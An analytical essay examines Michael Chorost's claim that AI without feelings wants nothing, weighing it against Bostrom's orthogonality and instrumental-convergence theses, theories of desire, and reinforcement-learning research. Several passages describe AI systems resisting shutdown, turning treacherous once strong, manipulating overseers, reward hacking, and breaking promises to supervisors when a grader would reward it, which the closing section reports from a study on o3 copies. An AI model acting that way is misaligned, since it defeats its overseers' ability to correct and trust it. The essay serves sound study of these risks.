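# Michael Chorost's "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve" and the claim that AI without feelings wants nothing

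## Chorost's essay and the view it opposed

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, even without malice. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). In "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve" (Slate, 2016), the American science writer Michael Chorost replied that Bostrom had overlooked what it takes to want something. He argued that an AI without feelings cannot want anything and so has no impetus to harm anyone, while an AI with feelings would have to live among humans who reward and punish it, and would become moral to survive. He concluded that people should let AI evolve.

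### Bostrom's scenario

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's book describes several ways one might end human life, and Chorost picked out a scenario in which an AI uses advanced manufacturing technology to cover the planet's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing centres and rocket launchers. Humans die because they lose their habitat. In the longer passage, which Quotewise reproduces, Bostrom adds that the AI might take human brains apart and scan them if they held information it could use.

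Bostrom describes the solar panels as installations the AI would use to "maximize the long-term cumulative realization of its values", whatever those values are. Chorost quotes these words, but a few paragraphs later he writes that a dangerous AI would have to be able to say "I want to tile the Earth in solar panels", which treats the panels as the goal rather than a means. The slip matters because Bostrom's case depends on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and things it pursues because they are useful.

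Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had set out that case as two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His example is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count sand. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and leaves open how hard it would be to build any particular one. Bostrom accepts that a very dim system might be unable to hold a complicated goal. He adds that even if there are objective moral facts, a machine might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty is needed to recognize them.

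He does think that simple goals would be easier to build in than humane ones. In the book excerpt that Slate ran in 2014, and that Afflictor partly reposted, he argues that a programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but would have a much harder time writing code that measures human flourishing.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It will calculate more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It will also calculate more with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy. Bostrom adds that most agents would have reason to keep their final goals unchanged and to improve their reasoning and technology. A modest goal might not prevent this, because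 a machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom grants, for example, that grabbing resources may not benefit an agent that competes with others of similar power. Chorost's machines would start out in roughly that position, or a weaker one, surrounded by humans.

Together, the theses describe a machine that is dangerous without being hostile. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about the book, Bostrom applied them to an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate humans because they could turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as material. He said most such goals are not evil in themselves, and the trouble comes from the subgoals.

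### The essay's two arguments

Chorost has had severe hearing loss since birth, and regained part of his hearing in 2001 through a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. He described this in his memoir *Rebuilt: How Becoming Part Computer Made Me More Human* (2005), and in *World Wide Mind* (2011) he wrote about the coming integration of humans, machines and the internet. He wrote the essay on AI for general readers, as part of a Slate series on new technologies.

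The essay runs quickly and does not lay its premises out, but it contains two separable arguments. The opening one concerns AI without feelings, where a feeling is any state that the system having it experiences, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neither. (Chorost also says "sensation".)

1. A machine threatens humanity only if it values some outcome, acts towards it independently, and thinks up ways round human resistance.
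2. Valuing something requires feeling, and independent action requires wanting.
3. Existing software has no feelings, and computer scientists do not know how to give it any.
4. Existing software therefore wants nothing, and will neither pursue a goal of its own nor fight off interference.

His other argument takes up an AI that has acquired feelings.

5. An AI that wants things lives in a world of rewards and punishments, some of which come from humans.
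6. While humans dominate that world, the AI must bargain with them for what it needs, and it will meet resistance when it behaves badly.
7. To survive there, it must develop a humanlike sense of right and wrong.
8. Once a species with moral intuitions can reason, its morality tends to improve.
9. By the time the AI could imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it will know that doing so is wrong.

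Chorost's example of an AI without feelings is AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo takes no pleasure in winning, he writes, and cannot announce that it would rather play chess today. This describes the software of 2016, whereas Bostrom was writing about machines that nobody had built. Chorost's argument extends to future machines through premise 2, that valuing requires feeling. If that premise is true, extra capability alone will never make an unfeeling machine dangerous in the way Bostrom describes. Chorost gives the premise little support. He says that animals use sensations as a shortcut for knowing what is good for them, and that evolution kept sensations for that reason. That may explain why animals have feelings, but it leaves open whether something else could do the same job in a machine.

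The philosopher John Searle had already used a similar argument against Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the core of it in a 2015 reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Searle held that a malicious motive is worth fearing only if it is real, that it cannot be real without consciousness, and that computers merely behave as if they had beliefs and desires. Chorost replaces consciousness with feeling, then asks what would happen if a machine came to have feelings.

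The answer relies on another philosopher, Peter Singer, who compares reasoning to an escalator. Once people have to give reasons for taking a larger share, others can question those reasons, and standards rise. Singer was writing about humans, and Chorost extends the idea to machines. The argument is also missing a step at the end. Premise 9 concerns what the AI will *know*, and many people know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. On a charitable reading, the moral sense Chorost has in mind consists partly of feelings. He derives it from sensations, starting with something as crude as finding energy good and its absence bad, so his AI would presumably be averse to wrecking the biosphere as well as know that it shouldn't. That reading also fits his view that nothing acts without wanting to.

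Timing is a harder problem. The pressure towards morality comes from human power, so the AI's moral sense has to form and become permanent while humans are still more powerful. Bostrom had described a machine in which this does not happen. An excerpt from the book, Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and openly pursues its own values once it is strong enough. Chorost does not discuss this possibility. He needs a reason to think that his AI's good behaviour would be more than a strategy for surviving among humans.

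Any AI either has feelings or lacks them, so Chorost's two arguments cover every case, and he intends to show that both kinds are safe. His reassurance needs both arguments, but either can fail without the other. If a machine can pursue goals without feeling anything, the account of moral development offers no protection from it, because that account begins with a machine that has sensations. Unfeeling machines may still be harmless if moral development is unreliable, but evolving machines with feelings would then be dangerous.

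Mike Smith took the latter position three days after the essay appeared. In SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016), he agreed completely with Chorost's opening argument but called the idea that evolved intelligence would inevitably be moral "dangerously naive". He preferred to leave evolved instincts out and keep AI as a tool. Chorost's own reasoning makes that choice attractive, because if AI without feelings poses no threat, there is no safety reason to add them. The case for letting AI evolve then has to rest on something else, which in the Slate essay seems to be the appeal of an "authentically new intelligent species".

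Chorost never mentions the orthogonality thesis by name, and he may not reject it. His argument about unfeeling software doesn't address which goals can accompany intelligence, because he disputes whether such software has goals at all. His account of moral progress comes closer to contradicting the thesis, because in it reasoning and decency rise together. But Bostrom claims only that there could be a brilliant machine whose sole final goal is to count grains of sand, while Chorost claims that a machine with wants would not stay indifferent to morality in a world run by humans. A person could accept both claims. The disagreement would then be over what sort of machines people are likely to build and how long humans would stay in charge of them.

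### Resources and environments

Before making his own argument, Chorost reports the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam's point that even a superintelligence would need time and resources to invent technologies that could destroy humanity. Faster chips, for instance, require expensive fabrication plants as well as clever designs, so the machine would have to take part in the human economy.

Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a rebuttal for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, treated this point as Chorost's and agreed that the machine would of course need time and resources. Conn's concern was that a system cleverer than its overseers could get what it needed without their realizing what it was doing. Conn did not explain how, and took that ignorance as a reason to study AI safety now. Bostrom had sketched an answer in the Oxford University Press interview, suggesting that a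 superintelligence with no direct means of acting on the physical world might manipulate people into doing its bidding. Naam's point is therefore a reason to expect delay, which would help only if somebody noticed in time what the system was doing.

Chorost's account of moral development relies more than he acknowledges on machines' dependence on human factories. Human rewards and punishments have force because a machine that needs those factories has to deal with the people who run them. They would lose that force if the machine no longer needed the factories.

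Chorost also makes a side claim about why only biology has produced feelings so far. Following the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, he argues that living things have an advantage in being wet. Water suspends information-bearing molecules and helps them interact, so a great many sensitive feedback loops can run at once on a molecular scale. He says computers come nowhere near this, citing a 2012 article in *Neuron* that reported scientists were still struggling to model the activity of a quarter of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

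Chorost anticipates the objection that a brain still only processes information, which other materials could in principle do too. He replies "Maybe", then argues from a system's environment instead of its material. He holds that an information system's complexity is generally proportional to the complexity of its environment, because a system that fell short would not survive. "Aqueous information systems" have had to cope with extremely complex environments for billions of years, while a computer takes in and sends out streams of bits, with ample power and nothing to fear or gain. Chorost concludes that computers are too simple to be aware of anything, and that this is why AI is no threat.

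Conn took him to be saying that a machine with humanlike wants must consist of biochemical material. That is a little unfair, given the "Maybe" and the fact that the machines Chorost hopes to evolve are robots. His rule about complexity is weaker. He cites no evidence for it, and it concerns things that perish when they fit their surroundings badly. Engineers build computers and keep them running, so it is unclear why the rule should apply to computers. The simplicity of computers is also not a separate reason for calm. It matters only because it is supposed to rule out feeling, and an AI without feeling is safe only if premise 2 is true. The passage does contain the idea in the essay's title, that if harsh and complicated environments produced feelings in animals, a similar environment might produce them in robots that reproduce.

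### Shermer's use of the essay

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, brought the argument to more readers in 2017. His column in the March issue of Scientific American, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, gave four reasons for doubting predictions of an AI catastrophe. First, the predictions require a long chain of ifs, any one of which might fail. Second, progress in AI had been slower than forecast, which left time to build in checks. Third, the doomsayers wrongly model machines on natural intelligence. Fourth, to suppose that a computer "wants" to turn the world into paperclips is to suppose that it has emotions. Here Shermer quotes Chorost's remark that an AI with wants will live among rewards and punishments. He cuts the quotation off just before Chorost says that such an AI will have to develop a moral sense, so readers of the column don't learn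 why rewards and punishments should make it safe.

Shermer's longer article for *Skeptic*, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, describes Bostrom's paperclip maker as a machine that "apparently doesn't have an off switch". This misses the point of the example, since Bostrom's machine may well have a switch, which would give it a reason to get rid of the people who could use it.

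In this article, Shermer drew on the other half of Chorost's case, the claim that an AI without feelings will be unable to want anything. Torres (2017) quotes him repeating it in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a response in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Torres called this perhaps the most egregious error in Shermer's piece, arguing that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without having feelings.

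## Whether wanting requires feeling

In Slate, Chorost argues that a machine without feelings wants nothing. He also links wanting to action, including the "counteractions" of a machine that meets resistance. He treats "want" as having a single meaning, but people use the word in at least two senses.

Wanting an outcome in the *felt sense* means being drawn to it by a feeling about it. Wanting it in the *behavioural sense* means reliably choosing actions that bring it about, and changing them when something is in the way. A thirsty person usually wants water in both senses. She feels the thirst, and if the kitchen tap is dry, she tries the bathroom.

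If Chorost uses "want" in the felt sense, wanting requires feeling by definition, but a machine without feelings might still overcome human resistance. If he uses it in the behavioural sense, a machine that fights off interference does want something, but it may not need feelings to do so. His conclusion follows only if nothing can want in the behavioural sense without also wanting in the felt sense, which is a substantial claim about how minds and machines work.

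### Theories of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with Nora, who desires tea. She typically makes herself a cup, feels an urge for tea if she can't have one, enjoys the thought of it and finds her mind returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) identifies three main candidates: desires lead to action, involve pleasure, and make reward-based learning possible.

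The action-based theory of desire is the most widely held. On its usual version, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her tea. The reference to belief is meant to exclude cases like that of a woman who stutters, who is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. The philosopher Dennis Stampe offers a counterexample even to this version, in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way. The theory may therefore count too many things as desires, but its definition of desire does not include feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that the same is true of the tradition descending from David Hume, which identifies a desire by the role it plays, together with belief, in producing action.

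Pleasure-based theories of desire fit Chorost's claim much better. In a simple version, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind, partly because he thinks desire requires consciousness. But he also argues that there could be creatures with no disposition to act at all that would still desire whatever would please them. Desire on this view is separate from action, so we can't infer what a machine will do from the fact that it enjoys nothing.

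Carolyn Morillo's theory would support both of Chorost's links. She argues that episodes of pleasure are identical to the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by the brain's reward system, and that these events, together with beliefs, cause action. But the theory is partly a claim about brains, and experiments on rats have cast doubt on it. Even if it were true, it would not show that only pleasure could make a machine act.

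Timothy Schroeder accepts much of the same neuroscience but draws a different conclusion. He holds that the reward system produces a form of unconscious learning, that pleasure is one of its effects, and that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. On this view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people will find this outlandish. Other theories are harder to apply to machines. Some philosophers hold that to desire a thing is for it to appear good, which gives Chorost's claim some support if such appearances have to be conscious. Others hold that a desire needs only enough of the features typical of desires, so a machine that pursues outcomes but feels nothing may be a borderline case.

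Chorost's order of explanation is also unusual, because he explains wanting in terms of feeling. According to The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire*, the dominant view among philosophers explains pleasure in terms of desire, so that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. Chorost may be right, but he can't take his order for granted. And even if philosophers agreed to reserve the word "desire" for beings with feelings, that choice of words would not determine what a machine could do.

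### Evidence from brains

The best scientific support for Chorost comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many of these patients kept their intelligence, memory and language, but felt little about matters that would once have moved them, and they managed their lives badly. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes offering one patient two appointment dates. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then readily accepted the one Damasio picked for him.

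Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients in 1994 with a card game. Players turned over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card in play money but carried penalties of $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card but carried penalties of $250 in every ten, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually came to favour the decks with the smaller payments, while the patients kept returning to the losing decks.

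In a 1997 version with ten healthy players and six patients, the researchers also measured sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat before they reached for a losing deck, and the patients did not. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Damasio's explanation is that bodily feelings normally steer people away from options that have hurt them before, and that reasoning alone is a poor substitute.

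This is good evidence that feeling helps humans decide, though the card game results have another possible explanation. The losing decks look attractive at first because their penalties come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that similar patients did about as well as healthy people when the experimenters rearranged the cards so that losses appeared early. The patients may therefore do badly in the original game because they have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay.

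Even on Damasio's reading, the result does not establish Chorost's claim. Chorost writes that without wanting there is "no impetus to do anything", but the patients still turned over 100 cards, even though they chose badly. They also had some feelings left, since they still sweated after wins and losses, so the experiment did not test a mind without feelings.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson provided evidence on the other side in 1998, when they asked whether the brain's dopamine system produces pleasure. They used a toxin to remove up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube to survive. But when the experimenters put sugar and bitter quinine solutions into their mouths, the rats licked their lips at the sugar and gaped at the quinine, as rats normally do. They could also still learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and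 Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" a reward but not for "liking" it. This counts against Morillo's view that the dopamine system constitutes pleasure, because pleasure seems to have survived the system's loss.

Those rats showed liking without wanting, which doesn't contradict Chorost's claim that there can be no wanting without feeling. A 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein bears on that claim more directly. They electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, which made rats eat but did not make them react to sugar with more signs of pleasure. The stimulation had made the rats want food more without making them like it more. Chorost could reply that the rats may still have felt an urge, which is a feeling even if it isn't a pleasant one, and that the rats' facial reactions cannot rule this out.

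We can't learn much about machines from either line of research. Damage to a human brain shows what that brain relied on, and evolution may have used feelings for this because they were available. A rat whose wanting and liking have been separated probably still feels a good deal. To find out whether a machine needs feeling to adapt its behaviour to resistance, it is more useful to look at how a machine produces such behaviour.

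### A planner and a blocked road

A planner is a program that compares possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected score. This is a form of *optimization*, which means searching among options for the one that scores highest on some measure. The rule is

a* = argmax Σ P(outcome | action) × score(outcome)

For each action, the program multiplies the probability of each possible outcome given that action by the outcome's score, then adds up the results. "Argmax" means the action with the largest total, and a* is the action the program chooses.

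Suppose a robot has to deliver a solar panel to a building site. Its programmer gives on-time delivery a score of 10, late delivery 6 and no delivery 0. The direct road gets the panel there on time with probability 0.9, and a detour gets it there late with probability 0.95. If either route fails, the panel does not arrive. Then somebody puts a barrier across the direct road, the robot's camera detects it, and the program lowers its estimated probability of success on that road to 0.05.

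| Action | Expected score, road clear | Expected score, road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Detour | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the direct road when it is clear and the detour when it is blocked. Taking the detour is a mild counteraction in Chorost's sense, and it came from rerunning the same calculation with one number changed. The formula contains probabilities and scores, and no term in it represents a feeling.

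The counteraction can also be forceful. Suppose the robot can push the barrier aside, and that this gets the panel there on time with probability 0.7. Pushing has an expected score of 7.0, higher than the detour, so the robot pushes. It does this because the programmer left the barrier out of the score, not out of hostility towards whoever put it there. If the programmer subtracts 4 points for damaging the barrier, the expected score for pushing falls to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.0, and the robot goes back to the detour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, describes the general problem. A system that optimizes an objective based on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about those variables.

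Chorost also says that today's computers can't even want to keep existing. The robot's score doesn't include its existence either, but if somebody switches the robot off, it delivers nothing and scores 0. If the program could represent the switch, and had an action that kept the operator away from it and gave an even chance of late delivery, that action would score 3.0 and the robot would take it. Most delivery robots have neither the knowledge nor the action, but engineers could give them a richer model of the world and more options without adding a feeling.

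A defender of Chorost might object that choosing from a short list is much simpler than imagining counteractions. That is true of the example, but ordinary route-finding software builds its routes from individual stretches of road, so it finds detours that no programmer wrote down. Inventing a clever way round a human defence would take a far larger search and a far better model of people. Perhaps no unfeeling system could ever do that, but Chorost would have to argue for this new claim about how much planning can be done without feeling.

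Chorost could instead say that the score is itself a kind of want, but then a machine can want things without feeling anything. If he says the score isn't a want because nobody feels it, then a machine can work around resistance without wanting anything. Either answer contradicts one of the two steps in his argument.

### The critics' analogies

Chorost's critics made the point with examples of varying quality. Conn notes that Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without wanting anyone to spell properly, and Torres asks whether a word processor needs emotions to correct them. Taken literally, Chorost's remark that nothing acts without an impetus is false of a spell-checker. But if the writer resists by ignoring the red underlining or turning it off, the program does nothing else to get the word corrected, so Chorost could accept the example without giving up anything important.

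The same goes for Torres's bulldozer. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that only emotional machines are dangerous, but it has no goal and won't steer round a concrete wall to reach more houses. MIRI's example of the trading firm Knight Capital is similar. In 2012, defective code made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Smith, who agrees with Chorost about wanting, had already allowed for such accidents when he warned against giving poorly programmed systems too much unsupervised control.

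The heat-seeking missile is a better example. Torres credits it to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2017), who used it in a blog post titled *Michael Shermer fails in his attempt to argue that AI is not an existential threat*. Shermer had argued that fears of AI falsely give computers human emotions such as aggression. Häggström replied that a missile steers left when it detects something warm to its left, and that no one thinks it needs aggression to do so. The missile also corrects its course if the target swerves, so it wants in the behavioural sense. It only barely qualifies, because it has few behaviours and cannot work out that a burning flare drawing it away is a trick.

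Conn's robot has the task of following a path to a destination. Its program ranks reaching the destination above keeping to the path, so it finds another route when it meets an obstacle. Like the planner, it does what Chorost says an unfeeling machine can't do.

AlphaGo, Chorost's example of software that wants nothing, is the most sophisticated of the set. Conn agrees that it doesn't want to beat anyone but says that its programming makes it try to win. Each move by a human opponent is an attempt to stop it, and AlphaGo responds by searching for a move that still leads to a win. It does this better than any human can, but it has no move that prevents somebody from unplugging it. Chorost is right that AlphaGo is harmless, but it is harmless because its model and moves are limited to the board, not because it lacks feelings.

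### Bostrom's wording, and Searle and Brooks

Bostrom's formulation of the orthogonality thesis avoids most of this dispute. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and in *The Superintelligent Will* Bostrom says that Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would help support it but isn't necessary. It would be enough if an agent's standing desires could override whatever its beliefs recommended, or if great intelligence did not bring any beliefs that motivate by themselves. He also considers a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for it.

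Bostrom does not show that such a system is possible. He says that the thesis would hold if somebody could build one and make it "motivated to pursue any given final goal", and a sceptic will question the word "motivated". But Bostrom's account of motivation is undemanding, saying only that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision-making. The delivery robot's scores meet that condition. The robot is also less alien than the system Bostrom describes, since its probabilities resemble beliefs and its scores resemble desires.

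The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called the shared subgoals in instrumental convergence "drives". Bostrom found the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both thought Bostrom's argument needed something more human. Searle argues that even Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. He accepts that a conscious programmer could make robots that kill every recognizable human in sight, but he finds it unrealistic that machines would set out to do so from beliefs and desires of their own. This is a large concession, because people facing such robots would have little reason to care whose desires lay behind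 them.

Brooks's claim is about difficulty, not the meaning of words. He argued that people who feared AI confused impressive progress on particular tasks with the enormous job of building "sentient volitional intelligence", and he expected robots to stay useful tools for decades. This is reassuring only if a machine must be sentient and volitional to be dangerous, which brings back the question Chorost left open.

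In its reply to both men, MIRI argues that psychological vocabulary is optional. One can say that Deep Blue "perceives" moves and has "goals", or only that it rearranges pieces into winning positions. A person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care which outcomes the program tends to produce and how good it is at producing them. Likewise, people can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether bears are conscious, although the answer matters to how people ought to treat bears.

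This seems right about prediction, and it rightly treats Searle's question as one about what we might owe to machines. MIRI also admits that it cannot rule out that an AI would need humanlike consciousness to match human planning, because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. This admission helps Chorost. If an AI did need such consciousness, feeling would be necessary in any machine able to outwit people, and Damasio's patients make that idea somewhat plausible. But such a machine would have feelings, so Chorost's reassurance about machines without them would not apply to it.

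### Borrowed goals

Chorost's best answer to all these examples is that the goals in them belong to somebody else. WGBH's *The ethics of the singularity* (2015) makes this point about Deep Blue, arguing that the intelligence, agency and interests it displays are ours. The robot delivers solar panels because a programmer made delivery worth 10 points. Left alone, it would never come to care about panels, and it will not take up another project when it finishes. This also makes sense of Chorost's phrase "independent action", which may mean choosing one's own ends more than finding one's own means.

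Part of this argument is correct and important. A planner without a score does nothing, and getting better at searching will not give it one. A chess program will not one day decide to rule the world. When a programmer has written down a narrow goal, people can also read and change it, as they did when they added a penalty for damaging the barrier.

But Bostrom's paperclip maker also has a borrowed goal, and the danger comes from what it does to pursue that goal. He never supposed that a machine would invent its own final goal. The robot pushed the barrier aside in pursuit of the score its programmer had set, although the programmer never asked for that and might have been appalled. A borrowed goal can also be broad. A person can ask a machine to make a company as profitable as possible, and almost everything in the world bears on that. The answer also assumes that somebody wrote the goal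 down, as the robot's programmer did, but engineers now make most advanced AI systems by training them.

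## How training gives AI systems goals

In Slate, Chorost wrote that a dangerous AI would have to "desire certain states and dislike others". He added that the software of 2016 could not do this and that computer scientists had no idea how to change that. He was right if he meant felt preferences, but AlphaGo already preferred some states to others in the behavioural sense. DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, had trained one part of it to estimate the chance of winning from any board position, and the program picked moves that led towards positions with high estimates. AlphaGo learned those estimates from millions of games it played against itself, without anyone writing them in.

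### Learning from reward

AlphaGo's training included *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a system repeatedly acts, partly at random, and a grader (usually another program) gives its behaviour a score, called reward. After each round, a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a program controls a character in a corridor with a coin at the right-hand end. The program has one parameter, θ, and the probability that the character goes right is

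p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is one half when θ is 0, and it approaches 1 as θ grows. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, after which the algorithm adds 1 − p to θ. Going left earns nothing and leaves θ unchanged.

| Rewarded trips so far | θ | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.91 |

The first trip to the right was luck. If the engineers switch the grader off after the tenth, θ stays at 2.26 and the character still goes right about nine times in ten. Reward served only to change θ, and the program contains no representation of it.

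Going right in an empty corridor is more a habit than a goal. But if the engineers train the program on thousands of levels with pits and monsters in different places, no fixed sequence of moves will score well, so the algorithm selects parameters that get the character past whatever is in its way. Such training can produce wanting in the behavioural sense. It also makes the goal harder to identify than the planner's, which a programmer had written down as a list of scores. Engineers can print out every parameter of a trained system and still be unable to tell what it is aiming at.

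### Goals that differ from the intended one

In the corridor, going right and going to the coin are the same thing, so both earn the same reward. Suppose the program has two parameters, *b* for a pull to the right and *c* for a pull towards the coin, and that it detects the coin only faintly, so the coin's pull counts for half. The formula for p now uses *b* + 0.5*c* in place of θ. Each success raises both parameters, but it raises *b* twice as fast because *b* has twice the effect. When *b* reaches 2, *c* is 1. If the coin is then moved to the left-hand end, it pulls the other way, the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the character walks away from the coin 82 per cent of the time, even though the engineers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

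In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment, to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a program that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

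More varied training can correct such a mistake. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to find cheese in a maze. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to head for the top-left region, taking the cheese if it lay on the way. Later in training, it went straight for the cheese.

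Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. In December 2016, eight months after Chorost's essay, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit targets worth points instead of finishing the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses this example to distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, as the boat agent did. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer, which the boat agent could not do because it had no concept of reward.

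Training can also strengthen a trait that the reward ignores. Suppose a language model answers half of its mathematics problems in a confident tone, and that 80 per cent of the confident answers are correct but only 40 per cent of the hesitant ones. The grader rewards correct answers and takes no notice of tone. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to the reward it earned, then

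change in share of confident answers = Cov(reward, confidence) / average reward = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17

Cov, short for covariance, measures how much reward and confidence rise and fall together. The share of confident answers rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although nobody asked for confidence. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an equation of this kind for reinforcement learning and note that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Their equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained.

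These cases weaken the reply that a machine's goals always belong to somebody else. The engineers wanted the CoinRun agent to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level, which no one had wanted. The agent did not choose that goal the way a person might choose a career, so if Chorost meant that kind of independence, he can still say that training has not produced it. But a goal that nobody chose is harder to correct than one that somebody gave the machine, because the machine's owner may not know it is there.

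### What language models pursue

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, to be an assistant that can carry out tasks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied the preferences that result from this training. They had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether each outcome could be given a number, its utility, so that a model generally chose the outcome with the higher number. No such numbers exist for a model that firmly picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. They found that more capable models made more consistent choices. They also tested whether a model values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which is the calculation the delivery robot used.

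The consistency of these choices is evidence against the view that models merely repeat scattered opinions from their training text. But the models made the choices by answering questions, and a model could answer consistently by predicting what one kind of person would say.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied behaviour instead. They tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it predicts its grader will reward. In ordinary training the two usually coincide, like the coin and the end of the level, so the researchers had to separate them.

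Researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For others, the documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and do a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran about 300 trials in each condition.

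| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late copy kept or broke its promise depending on which it believed the grader would reward, so it was changing its actions to reach the same result. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that tempted models to falsify reports.

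To check whether later copies had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers invented disagreements about trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence over the model grew during training when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The model's leanings changed comparatively little when those other parties disagreed among themselves. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

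The experiment covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the invented documents. The evidence so far supports the claim that reinforcement learning can give a model this aim, but not that it usually does.

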